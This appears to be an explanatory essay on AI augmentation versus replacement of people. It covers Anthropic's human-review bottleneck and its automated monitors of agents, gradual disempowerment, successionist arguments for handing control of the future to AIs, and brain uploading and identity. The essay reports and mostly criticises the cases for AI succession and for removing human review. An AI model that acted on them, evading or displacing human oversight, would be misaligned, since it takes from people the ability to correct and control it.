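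Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck. An October 2026 report on the company's workforce found that agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer who told the researchers it was like facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". The waiting gives the company a reason to let agents proceed without asking.

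Machines can do some of the checking. Claude now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it is merged. The company reviewed past failures of its claude.ai website and found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, which human engineers had let through. The benefit may be smaller for code that Claude wrote itself. Two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of faults will together miss only 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but up to 20 per cent if they share the same blind spots, as a model checking its own work might.

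Anthropic also uses AI to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time. One monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. People designed these filters and can change them, which gives them a meaningful kind of control. Like the control that Ashby's designer had over his society, it works for the dangers that somebody thought to specify.

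Better measures of oversight would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up with its pace. Standard tests of AI ability do not measure this. Neither does the number of merged code changes, because the record does not distinguish a hurried approval from a careful one. Counting changes that a team later reverses is more useful, but it misses faults that nobody has noticed.

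Laboratories also need a supply of people trained to review code. Since early 2025, the share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical staff has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent. The company tripled in size in a year, so it was still hiring more technical people overall. But engineers learn to spot bad code partly by writing code themselves, and a company that hires few beginners is relying on other companies to train its future reviewers. Experienced staff may also come to understand their work less well, much as doctors might lose skill when AI marks growths for them. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

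### Why a company might prefer a substitute

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that too much effort goes into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that help people do new things. Workers who use a machine to do more are still needed, so they can bargain for a share of what they produce with it, but workers whom it replaces lose that bargaining power. The trap in the title is that the machines' owners then gain political as well as economic power, while the people who have lost out are in a poor position to change the rules.

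Brynjolfsson finds a bias toward replacing people in three groups. Engineers like to measure a machine against a person, and matching human performance is a clear target. Managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new way of working. Governments, at least in the United States, tax wages more heavily than capital. Suppose a clerk's work costs an employer $100 in wages and $10 in payroll tax, and a program does the same work for $105. The employer saves $5 by replacing the clerk, but would keep him if the two were taxed equally.

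As long as AI needs direction, it makes researchers more valuable. But if agents spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for people, removing the wait could let each session do up to five times as much work. As agents become more capable, keeping a person involved holds back more work.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb object in *Do we want less automation?* (2023) that automating one person's work can augment another's. Satellite navigation automated a skill that taxi drivers had spent years acquiring, which let many other people drive for a living. A policy against technology that imitates human skills might have kept those people out. Markoff pointed out that augmentation does not guarantee that jobs survive either. Brynjolfsson's distinction is therefore more useful for asking who will be able to bargain than for sorting technologies into good and bad.

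Evidence from businesses is mixed too. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarises Anthropic's 2026 interviews with 58 of its customers. The firms mostly gained by doing more work or giving better service, and seldom by cutting costs. Only two reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation, but about two thirds said they had hired fewer people because of AI, while ten had hired more. People who would have filled jobs that were never advertised may not know that AI replaced them. One law firm found that its junior lawyers were losing practice because AI wrote the first drafts, so it had them correct the drafts alongside senior colleagues.

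Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much people use Claude for augmentation, defined as AI collaborating with people and enhancing their abilities, and how much for automation, defined as AI performing tasks directly. The first edition found 57 per cent augmentation and 43 per cent automation (Axios, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations from November 2025. Augmentation made up about 52 per cent of use on the consumer service, and automation about 45 per cent. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, automation made up about three quarters of use.

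The index classifies the exchange between person and machine and does not cover what happens afterwards. A tenant who asks for a complete letter and then checks every line would probably count as automating. If she discusses the letter with Claude for an hour and accepts everything it suggests, she would count as augmenting, though she has handed over more of the judgement. The consumer figures also leave out work that companies have fully automated, because it involves no conversation.

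### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from workplaces to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of the future without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and music needs performers and listeners. People can withhold their participation, which gives them influence even where they have no formal say.

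Suppose AI becomes a cheaper worker, a more obedient soldier and a better adviser. A city that depends on nurses and bus drivers has to make sure they can afford to live there. If machines did those jobs, a council could neglect housing, without wishing anyone harm, and still have a working city. Cities that spent less on residents would have more to spend on attracting machine-run businesses, and other cities would be under pressure to do the same.

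The changes could also reinforce each other. Companies that earned most of their money without workers could use it to press for laws that suited them, and AI-written news and entertainment could make those laws seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which have less need to tax their citizens and so less need to listen to them.

Norway is a counterexample among oil states. It became rich from oil but stayed democratic because it already had strong courts, parties and a free press. Governments therefore have reasons to respond to their citizens besides needing them. Most pensioners no longer work, for example, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because other people think they deserve it. But pensioners live among human workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether pensioners' votes would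 count for as much in a country where almost nobody was needed.

Another objection is that AI could defend people as well as replace them. If everyone had an assistant that faithfully served their interests, it could read the council's budget, explain what was happening to housing and help residents organise. People who lost influence in the past seldom had such help. The objection is strong if the assistants are faithful and ordinary people's are about as good as those of companies and governments. But a landlord's assistant would faithfully serve the landlord. Even if every AI did what its owner wanted, the owners would still compete with one another, and competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

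The argument is also difficult to test, because it gives no date or threshold and a slow loss of influence could look like ordinary politics for decades. The laboratories are a small early case. Their managers seem to need some people less, notably beginners, but still depend on senior researchers and compete hard for them. Governments are further behind. If the argument is right, the places to watch are those where people can now refuse to cooperate, such as the civil service, the police and the army. Votes and property rights depend on officials who enforce them, and a government that had automated those jobs would no longer have to worry about officials refusing orders.

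## Machines and brain copies as successors to humans

Kulveit and colleagues treat people's loss of influence as a disaster to prevent. Some scientists and writers think instead that machines should eventually take over, or that people should not mind if they do. Several of them hope to become those machines by having their brains copied into computers. That would make it hard to distinguish augmentation from replacement, because the machines that took over would have begun as people.

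### People who welcome a successor

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human culture would carry on without human bodies. This did not worry him. Platt reports in *Superhumanism* that Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040, displace people, and love them.

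Moravec did mind being left out. In *After Life* (1989), he wrote that a long life loses much of its point if people spend it listening to brilliant machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed moving human minds into machines. He did not think genetic engineering could keep up with machines, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and computer parts already switched billions of times. He called a genetically engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot". If he was right, the enhanced researchers Yudkowsky and Soares hope for could stay ahead of machines only for a while.

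Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, concluded in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". He expected people to replace their brains part by part until they had turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on machines that learn from rewards, thinks succession is inevitable. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single authority or shared view governs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. His conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as AI, so it leaves open whether the beings in charge would be people. He considers designed intelligence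 the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and says people can choose to be proud of it as their offspring.

Of Sutton's claims, people who want to keep AI under control dispute only the one that greater intelligence brings power. Intelligence doesn't reliably bring power among humans, but it might if the gap were as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. Even if succession is certain, that is no reason to welcome it, just as people don't have to welcome death because it is certain.

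Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who organises events on the subject, would welcome only some successors. In a *Wired* story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that the aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He wants it to have consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing new abilities and forms. In *AI After Us*, a conversation with Wright (2026), he also discussed kinds of succession to avoid. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held a similar view and now rejects it, describes Faggella's position as a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

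Elon Musk, who promotes brain implants as a way to keep up with AI, wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people, though Musk didn't say so outright.

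Other people in the industry seem more resigned than enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not want humans to lose power permanently, but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. He still thought that rule by a benevolent AI would be much better than everyone dying. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks, so her impression that such views are common there is anecdotal.

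People who hold these views are often called successionists. Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word obscures a larger group, who reject a separate AI successor but want transformed versions of themselves to replace the biological species. The two outcomes may differ little for people who aren't transformed.

### The argument for handing over

The moral case for succession does not depend on its being inevitable. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

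1. What a being can experience, understand and do gives its life value, whatever its body is made of.
2. Machines could have these capacities to a far greater degree than humans.
3. A future directed by such machines could therefore be far better than any that humans would direct.
4. People should bring about a far better future if they can do so without wronging anyone.
5. They can hand over to such machines without wronging anyone.

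It follows that people who could build such machines should let them take over. The premise about bodies is hard to reject. If visitors from another planet could suffer and fall in love, it would be cruel to ignore their pain just because they were made of silicon.

The premise about a better future does not follow from the two before it, because a very capable being can want terrible things. Valuing machines also does not commit people to obeying them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He may well be right if such systems have experiences. But respecting a neighbour's rights does not oblige a person to give him her house, even if he is cleverer and would enjoy it more.

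### Consent and inheritance

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition is hard to meet. If 90 per cent of the roughly eight billion people alive agreed to hand over power to machines, 800 million would still lose their say in the future against their will. People accept losing elections partly because another one is coming, but a transfer of power to superior machines might be permanent. A trial period wouldn't solve this, because people would still be in charge for as long as they could end it, and after that they would have no way to correct a mistake.

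Enthusiasts are also a poor guide to what other people want. When Minsky informally polled several audiences about his ideas, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends mostly wanted to live centuries longer.

Defenders of succession reply that every generation passes the world to the next without a vote. Minsky's talk of children and Moravec's "mind children" both rely on this comparison. But parents and children overlap for decades, need the same food and air, and can usually understand each other. Children also seldom dispossess their parents, whereas Moravec's own word, "usurped", implies taking rather than inheriting. Patel pointed out that even kinship would not be enough, because people would worry about handing power to future humans if they expected them to be Nazis. He suggested that AI should at least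 learn honesty and a refusal to do harm, as children do. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published an essay in favour of handing control to AIs that reflect on ethics. Forethought argues that the result only has to be better than the likely alternative, which may be poor, and that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway. It also proposes a bargain in which present human values govern the nearby region of space, while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

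The bargain would give people most of what they care about, and the AIs would give up little compared with the whole universe. But if the AIs became much stronger than people, only their own values would make them keep it. People help shape how their grandchildren's values change by arguing with them, but they would have no such influence on the conclusions of a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

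### A future that nobody experiences

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society with technology far beyond today's, in which nobody is conscious. Factories run and machines make discoveries, but no one enjoys any of it. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. If experience is necessary for anything to matter, handing the world over to such machines would be no better than extinction, whatever they achieved.

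Faggella's requirement of consciousness is meant to rule this out. The cosmologist Martin Rees sets the same condition in his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. But nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. A machine trained on human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any, and theories of consciousness disagree about which machines could be conscious.

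Some would gamble on replacing people with machines that might not be conscious, because the stakes are so large. If conscious machines could create a thousand times as much value as people, even a 1 per cent chance that they are conscious would give replacement ten times the expected value of keeping people. But large stakes also favour waiting. If the future could last a billion years, spending a century to find out whether machines are conscious would use up one ten-millionth of it. People might die out in the meantime, but at a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, the risk over a century would be about 1 per cent, far lower than the 99 per cent chance that replacing them now would leave an empty world.

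Consciousness alone may not be enough for people who want their successors to care about something recognisable. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes testing whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. If it couldn't, love, rivalry and family must have changed beyond recognition or vanished. The test is a good way to notice what might be lost, but it measures resemblance to humans, and beings who couldn't understand *Hamlet* might still have rich and happy lives.

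### Copying a brain into a computer

A successor that began as a human brain would seem to avoid many of these problems. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. In the most studied approach, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons and their connections. Researchers work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, and a computer runs the network, connected to a real or simulated body.

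Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the eye's. The retina sends the brain about a million results ten times a second, and he judged that a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, or a billion a second. He took the whole brain to do 10,000 times as much, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second. Supercomputers passed that figure early this century. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave much higher estimates, from about 10¹⁸ operations a second for a fairly simple model of each neuron to 10²² for a detailed one. The fastest supercomputers now reach the lower figure.

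Brain scanning is further behind. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simulation based on such a diagram correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which make the fly extend its mouthparts, though it left out much of the brain's chemistry and did not learn. In 2025 another project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. An earlier scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so a similar scan of the whole brain would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes.

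A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do, such as how strongly each connection acts and how hormones change it. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, and researchers still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. By 2026 nobody had emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one.

The historian Michael Bess, in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, objects that no snapshot of brain activity could capture a person, because a person unfolds over years among other people. He compares such a snapshot to a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The objection is right about a recording of one moment's activity, but an emulation would copy the connections that hold memories and habits, which are more like the score, and then run them. It would still need a body and other people for its life to continue in any ordinary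 way.

### Replacing Anna's neurons

Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of a woman, Anna, with artificial ones while she is awake, and each new part responds to signals exactly as the old one did. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes a version in which a robot surgeon simulates a clump of about 100 neurons, and the patient holds a button that switches between the clump and its simulation. She presses it, notices no difference, and lets the surgeon remove the clump. The surgeon repeats this until her whole brain is artificial, and she never loses consciousness.

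The button gives Anna less control than it seems to. There are about 860 million clumps, so testing each for one second would take her 27 years. The test also can't detect a loss of experience. If the artificial parts send the same signals to her mouth, she will say everything feels the same, whether or not it does.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if a patient's neurons were replaced with artificial ones and her brain worked as before, her experience would survive. If it faded, she would still sincerely describe bright colours that she could barely see, and would be badly wrong about her own mind even though her reasoning was sound, which he finds implausible. The philosopher John Searle imagined the opposite outcome, in which the patient goes blind and hears his own voice report that he can see a red object. Chalmers can reply that Searle's patient would need thoughts that the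 artificial neurons don't produce. This reply does not settle the matter, because some theories hold that consciousness depends on a brain's physical structure as well as on the signals it sends.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who criticises extreme enhancement, treats this uncertainty as a wager. If machines can't be conscious, a person who uploads dies. If they can, someone who declines still has other ways to live longer and think better. He concludes that declining is safer. His advice is sound for a healthy person with good alternatives, but less so for Anna if she is about to die.

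Even if experience survives, the person at the end may not still be Anna. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers considers replacing a brain 1 per cent at a time. Any one step seems unlikely to turn a person into somebody else, and if none does, the person at the end is the one who started. This reasoning is suspect on its own, since it would also imply that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left. Chalmers puts more weight on the unbroken stream of consciousness, and considers gradual replacement the safest way to upload.

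Suppose technicians read the settings of Anna's finished artificial brain and load them into a second body. Two women wake up, each with Anna's memories and each sure the flat is hers. They can't both be Anna, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are two people. Mind Matters (2025) makes a similar objection using three copies of a man called Smith. Moravec, however, thinks a person is a pattern, like a message, and printing a message twice does not create a second message. On his view, both women are Anna at first and become different people as their lives diverge.

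In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than identity. R consists of links such as memories, intentions and character traits. If only one woman had woken up, Anna would have had everything she could want from surviving, and a second woman waking up should not make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit therefore thought that being destroyed and replaced by an exact copy is about as good as ordinary survival.

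Others think that the second woman is a new being. One reason is that the first woman's brain never stopped working, while the second woman's started up this morning. Her different matter is a weaker reason, since by now the first woman has none of Anna's original brain either. Chalmers leans towards calling the copy a new being when the original is still alive. This makes him less sure about scans that destroy the brain, since killing Anna doesn't seem to make a copy any closer to being her. Philosophers who hold that a person is a living animal go further and say that Anna ceased to exist at some point during the operation, so both women are new.

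This disagreement matters to Anna if the technicians plan to switch one body off. Moravec dismisses the instinctive fear of that as an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when people had only one copy. But he also wrote that killing either woman after a year of separate life would be murder. So he and his critics agree that there would be two people within a year, but disagree about the time before that. By then, the second woman is an independent agent who started with Anna's aims but could abandon them.

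### When a mind can be copied and sped up

Moravec looked forward to a control marked "speed", which an emulated person could turn up a thousandfold. At that rate, Anna's copy could do 333 days of thinking while a supervisor slept for eight hours. The supervisor could read a report in the morning, but she couldn't follow the work.

Copying would affect more people than speed would. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of running a copy. Suppose Anna is an accountant who earns $40 an hour, and a computer can run her copy for $2 an hour. As long as accounting pays more than $2 an hour, making another copy is profitable, so wages would fall towards $2, which no accountant with a body could live on. In a town with 100,000 other voters, 100,001 copies of Anna could outvote everyone else unless the law denied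 them a vote, which would be hard to justify if each copy is a person.

The emulations would have human memories and feelings, but they might be copies of very few people. If ten people agreed to be copied a million times each, ten million workers would share ten personalities. Employers would presumably choose people who rarely complain. The owner of a computer could also pause, edit or delete the workers who run on it, so an emulated person might be less free than she was in her body.

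Bostrom describes how competition in such a world could lead to the Disneyland without children. Copies that gave up hobbies and friendships would earn more than those that didn't. Firms might then replace parts of the copies' minds with standard software, until so little of each remained that nobody was left to have experiences. The process could begin with real people and be profitable at every step.

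### Enhanced person or successor?

Four tests help distinguish an enhanced person from a successor: whether memory and character continue, whether the aims came from the person, whether the person agreed, and whether the person benefits. In cases like Anna's, some tests point to an enhanced person and others to a successor.

| Case | Memory and character continue | Aims came from her | She agreed | She benefits |
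|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's neurons replaced over years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if experience survives |
| A copy made while Anna lives on | Yes, in the copy | Yes, at first | Yes | The copy does |
| A lifelong mimic that takes over at her death | Only in its behaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
| An uploaded Anna edited by her employer | Partly | No | No | The employer does |
| A new AI to which governments hand power | No | Only in part, at most | Perhaps not | Only if the AI cares about her |

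Moravec imagined a mimic, a small computer, perhaps worn like glasses, that watches a person for decades, learns to imitate her, and moves into a mechanical body when she dies. If that person were Anna, the mimic might pursue her aims more faithfully than her own children would, and her friends might be glad to have it. But Anna would be dead, and the mimic might feel nothing. It continues her life if the test is whether her aims are still pursued, but it replaces her if the test is whether she benefits.

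The copy's consent is less clear than it appears in the table. She remembers agreeing, but she also remembers expecting to go home to her flat, and she may now learn that it belongs to the original woman. No one could have asked the copy beforehand, because she did not exist.

Memory alone is a poor guide too. A woman with severe amnesia loses most of her memories without becoming a successor, while the copy that Anna's employer edits may remember everything and want only to work. The source of a copy's aims matters most for human control of the future, but whether Anna's experience continues matters more for her survival. Someone could therefore reasonably call a copy a success for human values and still refuse to be copied.

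### Replacement by degrees

Agar argues that people can replace themselves through changes less extreme than uploading. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he calls an enhancement radical if it raises important abilities far beyond what humans can now achieve, and moderate if it keeps them within or near the present range. He thinks moderate enhancement can be good, but argues that radical enhancement can change people so much that they lose their connection to the experiences, achievements and relationships they used to value. The person who wanted the improvement may then no longer exist, in any sense she cares about, to enjoy it.

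This could happen gradually. Parfit distinguished direct links, such as remembering last year, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links from day to day. If Anna keeps 90 per cent of her memories, aims and attachments from each year to the next, the chain never breaks, but she has about 35 per cent of what she started with after ten years and about 4 per cent after 30.

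Moravec's own account of life after uploading fits this worry surprisingly well. An accelerated mind would get bored, so its owner would first delay the boredom, then enlarge her memory, then take in other people's skills and memories, until she remembered mostly other people's experiences. Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes a later essay in which Moravec admits that such a mind could no longer be considered human. Filiss adds, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." Brad Leithauser (1989) raised a related doubt in *No Loyalty to DNA*, his *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*. He suggested that mortality shapes human lives so deeply that a person who could not die might not be human.

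The usual reply is that children already go through a change this large. A woman of 40 shares few aims with the four-year-old she was, yet people consider her the same person. This shows that a person can survive great change, and that losing old interests can be worth it. The comparison is weaker for an adult because, unlike a four-year-old, she has commitments such as a marriage, friendships and unfinished work that depend on her remaining roughly who she is.

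In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom answers the worry about identity by describing changes that would preserve it better. They would be gradual, add abilities without removing old ones, and leave the person her memories, her relationships and many of her basic desires. She would freely choose each step. Agar's objection is much weaker under these conditions. But Moravec's uploads would violate several of them, and so might the changes made by anyone who had to compete with faster rivals. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari questions the assumption that the posthuman state would be better for us at all.

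Choosing each step freely also offers less protection than it seems. After 19 changes, the woman who agrees to the twentieth has tastes shaped by the first 19, so her approval is weak evidence that Anna would have wanted the result. If Moravec's backup copies existed, engineers could run one from before the first change and ask her about the result. She might be delighted, horrified, or unable to understand it, and running the copy would create another person.
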